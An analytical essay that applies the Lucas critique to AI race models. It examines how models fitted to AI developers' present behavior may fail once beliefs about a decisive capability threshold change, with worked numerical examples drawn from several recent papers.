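# The Lucas critique and AI race models calibrated on present behavior

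## What is the objection to fitting an AI race model to present behavior?

An AI race model is a formal model of actors, usually companies or states, competing to develop advanced AI first. Each actor chooses how fast to go, how much to spend or how much effort to put into safety, and the modeler works out what happens when each takes the others into account. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues and mentions others, including one that draws on evolutionary game theory and one that treats the race as a bidding contest. Researchers still use idealised races of this sort, as in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of how language models play them.

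In *To regulate or not*, Han and colleagues (2019) cited the lack of data as a reason for building a race model. Developers have since left a longer record of spending, release dates and safety commitments, which makes it tempting to calibrate a race model, meaning to set its numbers so that its output matches observed data.

The Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, is an objection to the common practice of using a model fitted to present behavior to predict future behavior, because behavior can change when expectations change. In an AI race, the most important expectation is about the decisive threshold, the level of capability at which actors believe that the leader gains a lasting advantage or that everyone faces a serious risk of catastrophe. If developers now act as if they think the threshold is distant or doubtful, a model fitted to their behavior may fail once they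 think it is close, which is the period that most users of the model care about.

### Fitting the habit or fitting the reasons

Sargent (1980), in *Rational Expectations and the Reconstruction of Macroeconomics*, used American football to illustrate the problem. A team has four tries, called downs, to move the ball ten yards. On fourth down, deep in its own half, it usually punts, which means kicking the ball away so as not to lose it near its own goal. In Sargent's example, Houston punts in this situation 100 percent of the time in one game, 93 percent in the next and 100 percent in the two after that. A forecaster who knows nothing about football can extend this record to next week's game, even against a new opponent, and will probably be right. But if the league announces that teams will have six downs, everyone who understands the game will stop expecting a punt on the fourth.

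Houston's habit is a decision rule, a mapping from an actor's situation to its action. Reduced-form calibration fits the decision rule or the trend directly, without modeling the goals and beliefs behind it. Structural calibration fits the payoffs, beliefs and technology from which the modeler then derives the decision rule. In football, those would include the value of a touchdown and how far the kicker can kick. A forecaster who knows these can work out what a sensible team would do with six downs instead of four. For AI developers, reduced-form calibration might mean estimating how much one company's spending rises when a rival's does. Structural calibration would try to estimate how much each company values winning and what it thinks its spending achieves.

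An invariant parameter is a number that stays the same under the change that the model is used to study. When the league adds two downs, the punting rate changes but the kicker's range is invariant. A parameter that is invariant under one change may not be under another, since a heavier ball would change the kicker's range. A regime change is a shift in believed payoffs, technology, rules or players that alters the actors' decision rules.

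### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, aimed at the large statistical models with which economists compared government policies. Several of these models implied that a country could buy lower unemployment for good by accepting more inflation, a relation known as the Phillips curve. Ljungqvist (2018), in *Lucas Critique*, treats that inference as a classic case of the mistake. Lucas wrote the models in a single line:

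y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y is the state of the economy in a given period, x the outside forces that act on it (tax rates, for example), and ε a random shock. θ is a list of numbers the economist estimates from past data. To compare two policies, the economist runs the equation with a different future path of x for each and keeps θ fixed.

Lucas argued that θ summarizes people's decision rules, such as how much households spend out of their income and how much firms invest. People choose these rules to suit their situation, and any choice that involves planning ahead depends on how they expect x to behave. For example, a household needs some guess about its later income to decide how much to save. So when the process that generates x changes and people notice, their expectations change, which changes their decision rules and therefore θ. An economist who changes x while holding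 θ fixed is assuming that people will still expect the old x.

Lucas's consumption example shows how large the error can be. A household spends a fraction k of its permanent income, which is the steady yearly income worth as much today as the income it expects. It values a dollar next year at β dollars today. If, for illustration, k = 0.9 and β = 0.95, an extra dollar that the household knows to be a one-off raises its permanent income by 1 − β, or 5 cents, and its spending by k(1 − β), or 4.5 cents. If the household knows that the extra dollar will come every year, its permanent income rises by the whole dollar and its spending by k, or 90 cents. The household receives the same extra dollar this year in both cases, but its spending rises twenty times as much in the second because it expects the extra dollar to continue.

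An economist sees the household's income and spending but not its expectations. In the past, some changes in income lasted and some didn't, so the household's best guess about its future income was a weighted average of past incomes, with the weights shrinking by a factor of λ for each year further back. If λ was 0.6, an equation fitted to this history predicts that the household will spend k(1 − βλ), or about 39 cents, of any extra dollar in the first year. That is more than eight times the correct figure for the one-off dollar and less than half the correct figure for the permanent one. The household's tastes, k and β, are the same as before, but the equation fails because λ depends on a pattern of income that no longer holds.

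For the permanent dollar, the error shrinks over time, and by the fifth year the fitted equation gives 83 cents against a true 90. Lucas showed that the error does not always shrink. If the supplement grows by 3 percent a year and the household knows it, the household will spend about $2.09 for each dollar of the current supplement, borrowing against the larger ones to come, while the fitted equation settles at 86 cents. This case is a problem for race modelers because people who expect AI to matter a great deal mostly expect it to matter more each year.

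Lucas's second example shows that expectations about timing can matter as much. He compared an investment tax credit that firms believe is permanent with one that is offered often but always temporarily. The temporary credit gives firms a reason to buy equipment before the credit lapses. Assuming a cost of capital of 14 percent and depreciation of 15 percent, he calculated that its effect on the amount of capital firms want would be about seven times that of the permanent credit.

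Despite these problems, the models forecast well a few quarters ahead, as Lucas acknowledged. Forecasters achieved this by repeatedly refitting their equations and shifting the intercept whenever recent errors ran in one direction. Following Cooley and Prescott, Lucas described this practice as if θ, the equations' parameters, took a small random step each period. If the typical step is 1 percent, a forecaster's value for θ is off by about 1 percent next quarter and about 10 percent after a hundred quarters, and the typical error keeps growing without limit. Small short-range errors are therefore compatible with knowing nothing about the long run, and they are no evidence that a model can predict behavior under new conditions. The same applies to a race model that tracked three years of developers' spending to within a few percent, since a frequently redrawn trend line can do that too.

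Lucas claimed little originality for the idea. In *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws* (1944), Haavelmo had compared fitted economic relations to a table of a car's speed at each gas-pedal position, measured on a flat, dry road. Such a table is accurate, but it becomes useless as soon as any part of the car changes. Haavelmo said that such a relation has little "autonomy", a term he took from a 1938 paper by Ragnar Frisch.

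The economist Jacob Marschak came closest to Lucas's problem in 1953, when he asked how to forecast the effect of a sales tax that no government had yet tried (Heckman 1999, *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*). An economist who knows the demand curve and the supply curve separately can treat the tax as a gap between the price buyers pay and the price sellers receive, then solve for the new outcome. This works because, to buyers, the tax is a higher price, and prices have varied before. Lucas added expectations and decisions under uncertainty to this kind of analysis. Heckman concludes from Marschak's method that past data cannot settle what a policy will do if it brings a kind of uncertainty fundamentally unlike anything in the past.

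### From households to AI developers

In an AI race, y would hold each developer's capability, spending and safety effort. The outside forces x would include the supply of capital and chips, and the evidence about how near the threshold is. The parameters θ would include how strongly one developer responds to another. These parameters change with the believed stakes, meaning what an actor thinks it gains or loses at the threshold, weighted by how likely it thinks the threshold is.

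Suppose two companies compete for a prize of $400 billion, and each wins with a probability equal to its share of their total spending. Each thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the prize exists, so the believed stakes, V, are $40 billion. A company whose rival spends r does best to spend √(V·r) − r. If the rival spends $8, $10 or $12 billion, the company should spend $9.9, $10.0 or $9.9 billion, respectively. A modeler who fits a decision rule to these data will conclude that the company spends $10 billion whatever its rival does, and that rule will fit the data very closely.

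Then both companies come to think the chance is 40 percent, so that V is $160 billion. Against the same three levels of rival spending, the best replies are now $27.8, $30.0 and $31.8 billion. The company spends three times as much, and it also follows its rival upward almost dollar for dollar, which it never did in the data. Technology, law and the size of the prize are all unchanged. (The direction is a product of this particular contest. Add a shared risk of catastrophe, and higher stakes could make both companies slow down.)

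A modeler might never notice that belief in a near threshold is missing from the model. Haavelmo distinguished a factor's potential influence, which is how much the outcome would change if the factor changed, from its factual influence, which is how much of the variation in a given set of data it accounts for. If belief in a near threshold has barely moved during the years on record, its factual influence is close to zero, however large its potential influence, and leaving it out barely worsens the model's fit. Haavelmo thought this mistake was common. Observed relations look simpler than theory suggests, so researchers discard the elements that would have explained a later break in those relations.

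Some race models do include the missing variable. Han and colleagues use a parameter W for the time-scale of the race, where a small W means that AI supremacy is near. A modeler makes the mistake Lucas described if they measure how developers behave when they think W is large, then assume the same behavior when running the model with a small W.

The analogy is imperfect, though. Lucas wrote about governments changing policy, but the believed stakes in AI could rise without any government action, for example after a benchmark result or a rival's announcement. His criticism of models fitted to past behavior still largely applies, since, as Heckman notes, policy is only one possible source of change in the forces that people respond to. His account of how to forecast instead applies less well. Lucas thought economists could forecast the response to a new policy if it was a clear rule that everyone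 understood, because they could then work out what people would expect. If a change followed no announced pattern and people discovered it gradually, he thought the shift in θ would be unsystematic and unpredictable. A change in beliefs about AI looks more like the second case.

Households are also many and small. Each takes its income process as given, and their individual mistakes partly cancel in the total. There are only a few leading AI developers, and each one's x includes what its rivals do. The rivals' actions depend on their beliefs, including their beliefs about that developer, so when one company changes its mind, every other company's decision rule can change. A fitted spending rule also leaves out other moves available to the players. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* lists lobbying, collaboration, disclosure, and monitoring and punishing other players. However,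 an outsider can study a few large actors one at a time, read what they publish and sometimes ask them questions, which nobody can do with a whole economy of consumers.

The pace of change also matters. Heckman observes that Lucas compared one settled state with another and did not analyze the transition between them. Beliefs about AI may change slowly, and people can act on them long before any threshold. In the model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), the expectation of transformative AI is enough to change saving and interest rates today, partly because people expect faster growth and partly because they compete for wealth that will later give them control of AI labor. Present behavior may therefore already include some response to the threshold. That makes it harder to tell which regime the data come from, but it also offers some hope, because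 a modeler could try to measure how behavior has responded to small changes in the stakes.

### Four things that can change

The objection that "conditions will be different" is too vague to test. It covers four kinds of change, and a calibrated model can stay accurate under one of them but not another.

Reduced-form calibration is weakest when believed payoffs change while everything physical stays the same, as in the contest above. A structural model at least has a parameter for those payoffs, although someone must still supply its new value.

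Technology can change how much progress a given effort produces. If AI systems take over much of the research, a dollar or a month of lead may produce far more progress than it used to, and developers would have reason to act differently even with the same goals and beliefs about the prize. Lucas noted that technical change causes some of the drift in fitted numbers, separately from expectations. Structural calibration does not protect against this drift if the modeler fitted the old technology and assumed it would persist.

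A licensing law, a treaty with inspections, or liability for accidents can change the rules, as they changed for Houston. This is closest to the case Lucas had in mind, and his remedy has the best chance of working here because governments usually publish laws in advance and companies read them.

The players can change as well. A company may merge with a rival or run out of money, or a state may take over a private project. The fitted payoffs may then accurately describe an actor who no longer makes the decisions. A state that took over the leading developer would probably also introduce new rules and value winning differently. Data gathered afterward would show that behavior had changed but give little indication of which change was responsible.

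## Which AI race models does the objection apply to?

The objection applies to a race model to the extent that the model uses present behavior as a guide to later behavior. Some models extrapolate a trend from past counts. Others start with a speed of development and infer the payoffs that would produce it. Still others assume the payoffs and use almost no data.

### Extending a trend

*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025) simulates the economic output of China and the United States over twenty years. Its main conclusion, that China could catch up, comes from a version of the model in which AI agents produce output alongside human workers. In that version, a country's output depends on how many agents it has and how efficient they are.

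No standard count of software agents exists, so Qian and Liu looked for acceleration in a substitute, the number of industrial robots that each country installs per year. These are programmable factory arms, not AI agents in the usual sense. They fitted a quadratic curve to the yearly figures for 2014 to 2023. For the United States they obtained

A(t) = 26,648 + 2,416t − 140t²

where t counts years from 2014. The curve peaks at t ≈ 8.6, between the 2022 and 2023 figures, at about 37,100 robots a year. (Qian and Liu put the actual American peak around 2018, so the curve misses the shape of its own data.) After the peak the squared term takes over. The curve falls to about 19,000 robots in 2034 and to minus 452 in 2039, when the matching curve for China stands at about 1.15 million.

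A quadratic with a negative squared term eventually falls below zero, so the absurd number is no surprise. The more general problem is that the curve leaves out the firms that buy the robots. If wages rose or a government subsidized automation, American manufacturers would presumably buy more, but the equation has no term for either, which makes it the same kind of forecast as one based on Houston's punting record.

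Qian and Liu started their simulation from estimates of how many people use generative AI at work, 149.5 million in China and 44.5 million in the United States, rather than from this curve. They counted each user as an agent and assumed that China adds 5 million agents a year and that the American number grows at the same relative rate. They used the robot data only to justify letting China's yearly addition rise from 5 million to about 6 million over the twenty years. This uses a trend in factory equipment as a proxy for a trend in software, and also assumes that Chinese policy keeps it going.

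Qian and Liu treated efficiency in a similar way. American models' average benchmark lead over Chinese models was 21.7 percent at the end of 2023 and 3.4 percent a year later. Qian and Liu fitted a curve with at least two adjustable parameters to those two points, so the data could not have contradicted it. A year after that, the curve puts the lead below 1 percent. Their model holds American efficiency constant throughout, so American developers don't respond as Chinese developers catch up.

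The simulation isn't strictly a race model, because neither country chooses anything. But readers can easily take it for a forecast of a race, and Lucas's objection applies fully to it as a forecast. Qian and Liu acknowledge that technological breakthroughs, industrial policy and geopolitics remain highly uncertain. Each could change how many agents a country deploys, and the simulation can't be used to calculate by how much.

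### Working back from speed to payoffs

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, derives behavior from payoffs, as structural calibration requires. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power goes to capability research. A larger share brings an earlier arrival and a better chance at a commercial prize, but it leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys the stakes of all three. A lab's payoff is

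U = e^(−H) · e^(−rT) · (B + Πp)

The first factor is the probability that no catastrophe happens, where H is the whole industry's accumulated hazard. The second discounts the payoff at a monthly rate r until the lab's arrival date T. B is what the lab is worth without the prize, Π is the prize, and p is the lab's chance of winning it. Each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ, so κ measures the advantage of being early.

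If N identical labs each do the best they can given what the others do, they settle where

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

V is the value of a month, meaning the drop in accumulated hazard from arriving one month later, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. Under a common rule that sets one research share for all labs, the condition is V = r, because no lab can gain a lead when they all move together and because the rule is based on the full hazard, whereas a racing lab counts only the third that falls on itself. Racing labs put 50 percent of their computing power into research, finish in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they put in 0.06 percent, take 69 months and run a 6 percent risk.

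Gan, however, assumed the 50 percent share and then calculated how strong the contest must be to produce it. At that share, V is 8.3 percent a month. With three labs and r at 0.25 percent, Nr accounts for only 0.75 percent, so the contest must account for about 7.5 percent. Gan set π at one half, which makes κ 0.075 and means that a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds by 2.5. Nobody measured κ in a market. If labs raced at that speed for some other reason, such as pressure from investors or too much confidence in their own safety work, κ would include its effect as if it came from the prize.

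The other inputs don't come from observed behavior either. Gan took four of them from a worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for regulation. Gan describes these four as judgments that define an illustrative scenario. The table marks them as "scenario" and the numbers Gan chose as "assumption". Sorting the inputs by what they describe gives a rough idea of which ones might change.

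| Parameter | Value | Source | Describes | Could it shift near the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of takeoff at full speed | 18 months | Scenario | Technology, given the labs' effort | Yes, if AI speeds up research more or less than expected |
| Risk of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | Scenario | Technology, and what labs believe about it | Yes, as evidence about danger arrives |
| Risk under a safety-case regime | 40% | Scenario; Gan applied it to a 12-month pause | Technology | Yes, for the same reason |
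| Safety knowledge gained per month (σ) | 0.086 | Fit to the 40% | Technology | Yes, if AI does safety research |
| Research productivity (θ) | 0.017 | Fit to the 18 months | Technology | Yes, with the length of takeoff |
| Scale and shape of hazard | 0.38; 2.20 | Fit to the 75% and to the late-hazard share | Technology | Yes, with the risk |
| Share of hazard from having a model, rather than training the next | 50% | Assumption | Technology | Unknown |
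| Share of hazard in the later half of the capability scale | 75% | Assumption | Technology | Unknown |
| Returns to research computing (ε); speed-up over takeoff | 0.5; tenfold | Assumption | Technology | Yes, if AI changes how research works |
| Returns to safety computing (ψ, α) | 0.5; 0.5 | Assumption | Technology | Yes, for the same reason |
| Growth of computing power | Doubles every 6 months | Assumption | Behavior of investors and chip makers | Yes, with the believed stakes |
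| Capability research share | 50% | Assumption | Behavior | Yes |
| Safety research share | 5% | Assumption | Behavior | Yes |
| Number of labs (N) | 3 | Scenario | Players | Yes, through merger, failure or state takeover |
| Prize share (π) | 50% | Assumption | Payoffs | Yes, with beliefs about the leader's advantage |
| Contest sensitivity (κ) | 0.075 a month | Fit to the 50% research share | Payoffs, inferred from behavior | Yes, if a lead becomes harder to reverse |
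| Discount rate (r) | 0.25% a month | Assumption | Payoffs | Yes, if expected growth raises interest rates |

Growth in computing power depends on how much people decide to spend on chips and data centers, but in the model it continues at the same rate whatever the labs expect. Gan lists this as a limitation. The 5 percent safety share is more clearly a habit, because Gan's payoffs don't explain it. Those payoffs don't count revenue from customers, so a lab free to choose its safety share would move everything it now uses to serve customers into safety. Gan holds the share fixed and acknowledges that this restriction matters to the results.

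Deriving the research share from payoffs does help when the model has to predict how labs respond to a change. Suppose safety research became twice as productive. If labs kept their research share at 50 percent out of habit, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 32 percent. In Gan's model, labs respond to the lower danger by raising their share to the maximum of 95 percent, and the risk falls only to 44 percent. A model fitted to the habitual share would therefore overstate the reduction in risk by more than a third.

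Gan's robustness checks also show that the results depend on which number the modeler treats as invariant. Suppose the full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18. Gan first treated the research share as invariant, adjusting the payoffs by refitting κ so that labs still choose 50 percent. κ rises to 0.096 and the risk stays at 75 percent. Gan then held κ at 0.075 and let the labs choose again. They put 33 percent into research, and the risk is 66 percent. For a 9-month takeoff, no value of κ makes 50 percent an equilibrium, but with κ held at 0.075, labs put 95 percent into research and finish in 7 months.

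Gan holds κ fixed because it describes how the market rewards a head start, which need not depend on how long takeoff lasts. That assumption is more plausible than a fixed research share, but I wouldn't call it safe, since a month's lead is a much larger part of a 9-month takeoff than of a 36-month one.

Even a perfectly measured research share would leave the payoffs uncertain, because it determines only the product of κ and π. A weak contest for a large prize (κ = 0.05, π = 0.75) produces the same 50 percent share as a strong contest for a small one (κ = 0.15, π = 0.25). Observing that share can't distinguish the two cases, but they imply opposite responses to restraint. By Gan's formula for small changes, if one lab slows down slightly, its rivals slow down too when the prize is large and speed up when it is small. Gan's baseline is exactly on the boundary between these cases, so rivals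 do neither.

Labs may race hard because the prize is large or because they aren't very worried about the risk, so the prize inferred from a given speed also depends on how dangerous they think AI is. When Gan lowers the full-speed risk to 25 percent and refits, V at the 50 percent share drops to 1.7 percent a month, so κ is only about 0.01. A one-year lead then multiplies a lab's odds by about 1.1 instead of 2.5.

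In Gan's baseline, the contest accounts for about 94 percent of the gap between the level of V at which racing labs stop and the level at which they would stop under a common rule. Gan notes that the 50 percent target largely determines this figure, and that varying the prize while refitting κ cannot test it. Some conclusions depend less on the calibration. For example, Gan predicts that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls that six companies signed in September 2026, will not slow the race, because it leaves each lab free to choose its speed. Within the model, this prediction holds for any positive κ.

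Lucas's objection does not apply directly to Gan's published numbers, because Gan took them from a scenario about the takeoff, not from what labs do now. It would apply if someone took the obvious next step of replacing the assumed 50 percent with a research share measured at real labs today, refitting κ, and running the model forward. The new κ would reflect the labs' current doubts about the prize, which they may no longer have in the period being projected.

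### Assuming the payoffs

Most race models rely less on data than Gan's does. They date back to *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed how the value of arriving first can lead competitors to skimp on safety. Later models change the payoffs and the choices, but most still assume the payoffs and work out what rational players would do. Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model of two firms that share a risk of disaster also takes this approach.

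Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies the moment of deployment. Two players are close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and each decides whether to deploy first. The system is worth V if it turns out safe, which happens with probability π (a different π from Gan's). If it isn't safe, both players lose D, whoever deployed it. The first to deploy also pays a cost I, and the other player gets a share S of the value. The payoffs are

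First to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Other player: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same whether a player goes first or second, so it cancels when the player compares the two. Going first is better than going second whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π). But going first has a positive expected payoff only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which rises with D. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

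With I = 10, π = 0.8, S = 0 and D = 100, a player prefers to go first once V exceeds 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only above 37.5. At V = 25, the first to deploy expects to lose 10 and the other player 20, so each tries to be first. If D is 1,000, the upper limit rises to 262.5 but the lower one stays at 12.5, so a bigger catastrophe widens the range of V in which players race at an expected loss, without deterring them from racing.

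*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) builds on Tan's game and shows that the region exists exactly when D exceeds IS/((1 − 2S)(1 − π)). When the winner takes everything, any positive D is enough. If the other player gets a quarter of the value, D must exceed 25 in the example above. Kapelko assumes the parameters as well.

The result depends on an assumption about the rival's behavior as well as on the payoffs. A player at V = 25 compares losing 10 with losing 20 because it assumes the rival will deploy if it doesn't. If the rival would wait too, the player could wait and lose nothing for now. Tan deliberately treats the rival's acceleration as the default once a race is under way, and contrasts this with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players decide beforehand and mutual restraint can be stable. Tan assumes the rival would deploy,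 but whether it really would is an empirical question about behavior near the threshold.

Tan nevertheless applies the game to the present race, which a chart in the paper places inside the suicide region. Tan also finds the model consistent with how the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts warned of extinction. This is weak evidence for the model, because the two countries would also have sped up if their leaders thought catastrophe unlikely, or thought AGI too distant to affect this year's decisions. The canceled term would not explain the speedup in either case. Nobody has yet faced the decision in the model, so there are no observations of it to fit.

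Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race, because it would raise D for both players equally. This is the sort of forecast Lucas worried about, since it predicts behavior under changed beliefs, and it is sensitive to its assumptions even within the model. When Tan considers players who trust their own safety work more than their rival's, D no longer cancels, and a larger D makes each player deploy sooner. If a player in the example puts its own chance of safety at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, with D at 50, the lower limit falls from 12.5 to 6.25. Tan lists as limitations the identical D for both players, the shared rate of safety learning and the restriction to two symmetric players.

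*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result from different assumptions. In its model, two states each choose to race toward superintelligence or to pause. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. Both states lose C if there is a catastrophe. Racing improves a state's odds of winning, but a win by a racing state carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe.

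For equally capable states with W = 1 and little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible (σ = 0.1 in their notation, unrelated to Gan's σ), their formulas give two tipping points in C. Whatever the other does, each state races if C is below about 1.6 and pauses if C is above about 8.9. In between, each wants to match the other, so the outcome depends on trust.

The 15 percent is the only number in the game based on data, which come from surveys of expert opinion. Roussel and colleagues chose it as a middle figure for catastrophes broader than extinction, while median forecasts for extinction itself are often around 5 percent. They also state that this kind of game theory identifies stable outcomes and does not predict what the other player will actually do. Lucas's objection does not apply to the model if it is read as a conditional statement that these choices are stable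 given these payoffs. A change in expectations cannot make that statement false, because its truth does not depend on anyone having those payoffs.

But Roussel and colleagues say a moratorium is becoming more plausible, provided the other variables stay as they are. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration and the new national safety institutes as signs that states perceive a rising C. The condition that other variables stay fixed looks doubtful near the threshold. Progress that makes superintelligence look dangerous would probably also make it look possible, and in their model certainty that it is possible encourages racing. If uncertainty falls from σ = 0.2 to 0.1, the value of C above which each state pauses regardless of what its rival does rises from about 2.2 to 8.9. A state could therefore become three times as worried about catastrophe and still lose its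 reason to pause alone. Roussel and colleagues treat C as an objective cost rather than a belief, and their game is played only once. They list both simplifications as matters for future work.

A model that assumes its payoffs therefore faces the objection only when someone uses it to predict what people will do. Claiming that the world is in Tan's suicide region, or in the part of the moratorium game where the outcome depends on trust, requires estimates of how much the players value the prize, how bad they think a catastrophe would be and how likely they think success is. The evidence for these estimates is mostly what governments and companies say and do now. If their views change as the threshold approaches, the estimates can be out of date even if the game theory is correct.

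## Why would behavior change near a decisive threshold, and in which direction?

Near a decisive threshold, an AI lab has more to gain from winning, which gives it a reason to speed up, but also more to lose from a catastrophe, which gives it a reason to slow down. Whether it speeds up or slows down depends on quantities nobody has measured, and in some models either outcome is possible for the same values of those quantities.

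### More to win

A contest between two labs shows what a larger prize does by itself. It is the $400 billion contest again, with spending now called effort and ordinary profit added to the prize, and its numbers are purely illustrative. The prize is

R = F + qW

where F is the ordinary profit from leading the market, W is the value of a decisive advantage, and q is the probability that the labs give to that advantage being real. A lab that makes an effort x against a rival's effort e expects

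R·x/(x + e) − x

One more unit of effort raises the expected prize by R·e/(x + e)² and costs 1. The lab should stop adding effort when these are equal, which gives the best reply

x = √(R·e) − e

If e is larger than R, the formula gives a negative number, and the lab's best choice is to drop out. Ghosh and Goldberg (2023) study this kind of contest, which has only one equilibrium, in *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests*. When the two labs are identical, x equals e in equilibrium, so 2e = √(R·e) and each lab's effort is R/4.

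Let F be 1 and W be 100. When the labs think the decisive prize has a 1 percent chance of being real, R is 2 and each lab's effort is 0.5. When they think the chance is 20 percent, R is 21 and each lab's effort is 5.25.

Suppose a modeler watched the labs in the first period and fitted the correct best reply for that period, √(2e) − e. In the second period, a lab faces a rival effort of 5.25. The fitted rule gives √10.5 − 5.25, or about −2, so the modeler predicts that the lab will give up. In fact its best reply is √110.25 − 5.25 = 5.25, and it matches its rival exactly. The modeler had the right formula and the right prize for the period on record, and went wrong only by treating the prize as invariant. A cruder modeler who drew a flat line at 0.5 would be wrong by a factor of ten, but at least would not predict that a lab leaves the race. (Knowing R also leaves open how much of it is q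 and how much is W, a problem for structural calibration.)

Behavior can also change quickly. Ghosh and Goldberg prove that two identical players who take turns making their best reply get close to the equilibrium in very few steps. If effort starts at 0.5 and R is 21, the successive replies are 2.74, 4.85, 5.24 and 5.25. Effort rises tenfold in four moves, leaving little time to refit a model.

This assumes that both labs change their minds. If only one does, it values the prize at 21 while its rival still values it at 2. In equilibrium, the convinced lab roughly triples its effort, to 1.67, and the doubtful lab cuts its own by about two thirds, to 0.16. The doubtful lab slows down only because its rival has become harder to beat.

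The labs may not reach that equilibrium. Ghosh and Goldberg show that unequal players who take turns can fail to settle, and that happens here. When the doubtful lab's effort is 0.5, the convinced lab responds with 2.74. That is more than the prize is worth to the doubtful lab, so it drops out. The convinced lab can then win with very little effort, but once it cuts back, the doubtful lab returns. Real labs would presumably look more than one move ahead. Still, a model that compares only the old and new equilibria omits the period between them, which may be the period that matters.

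### More to lose

The contest leaves out catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the risk of catastrophe makes racing a bad choice even for the likely winner. They first set out the opposing view as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. In this game, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does.

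Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of these payoffs to matter, but treating them as amounts shows how a shared danger can change the incentive to race. Suppose that any racing, by one side or both, lowers each side's expected payoff by 2. A lone racer now gets 2, less than the 3 from mutual restraint, so racing is no longer the better response to a restrained rival. If the rival races, racing is still better, yielding 0 rather than −2. Each side therefore does best by matching the other's choice.

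They concede that racing may be warranted against a rival who is certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible and point out that a state can influence its rival through cooperation and deterrence. In the example, racing is the better choice even without certainty, as long as the rival's chance of racing is above one in three. If the shared loss is 9 instead of 2, the chance has to be above 80 percent. A bigger catastrophe therefore favors restraint here, whereas it made no difference in Tan's game because Tan assumed that the rival would deploy anyway.

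A game played once cannot show when restraint would begin. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models the race over time. Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and speed builds up into capability. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparedness, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can strike only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, and it permanently ends both firms' profits. The hazard, or rate at which disasters strike, stays the same or grows as that firm gets further above the threshold.

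Until then, a firm earns profit at the rate

e^(αA − βB)

where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and α is larger than β. Its own progress raises its profit and its rival's progress lowers it, but both gain if they advance together. This threshold is decisive because of the danger beyond it. A firm gets no special prize for crossing it.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two plans of action, which they call the racing profile and the pacing profile. Each specifies what a firm does in every possible situation.

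| Situation | Racing profile | Pacing profile |
|---|---|---|
| Leading capability is below the safety threshold | Full speed | Full speed |
| Firms are tied on the threshold | Full speed | Speed g, to stay on it |
| Firms are tied a little above it | Full speed | Pause until safety catches up |
| Firms are tied far above it | Full speed | Full speed |
| A firm is behind | Full speed | Full speed |
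| A firm is ahead, at or above the threshold | Full speed | Pace, pause or race, whichever pays most |

At the threshold, a firm weighs the profit growth it gives up by slowing from speed 1 to g against the time it gains without the hazard. If both firms slow down, each firm's profit grows at g(α − β) instead of α − β, a loss of (1 − g)(α − β). If one firm slows down alone, it loses (1 − g)α because its rival's progress keeps reducing its profit. Since the hazard may rise with distance, Fudenberg and Koh summarize it as an effective hazard, the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.

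The two amounts of lost growth divide the possibilities into three regions. These results hold for Markov perfect equilibria, in which each firm's speed depends only on current capabilities and the current threshold, and neither firm could gain by departing from its plan in any situation.

| Effective hazard | Result | With α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing is not | Below 0.5 |
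| Between the two | Racing and pacing are both equilibria | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, and the racing profile is not | Above 1 |

In Fudenberg and Koh's worked case, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the discount rate is 3, so permanent pacing and permanent racing are both equilibria. For tied firms on the threshold, pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.400 per unit of initial profit and racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345. The hazard grows in proportion to how far capability exceeds safety. By my arithmetic, firms that race have about an 80 percent chance of disaster within one period, the time it takes a firm at full speed to gain one unit of capability, while firms that pace have no chance of disaster.

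Both firms would rather that both paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. Suppose a firm on the threshold with a lead of 0.1 slows to speed g until its rival catches up. If the rival keeps racing afterward, the slowdown is worth 0.340 to the leader, slightly less than the 0.345 from racing all along. If both firms pace afterward, it is worth about 0.370. The leader's best choice therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up.

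Some AI executives have described their position in similar terms. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause as long as all his competitors were certain to join it. He answered, "I think so." *Racing to Ruin*, a companion paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), quotes the exchange.

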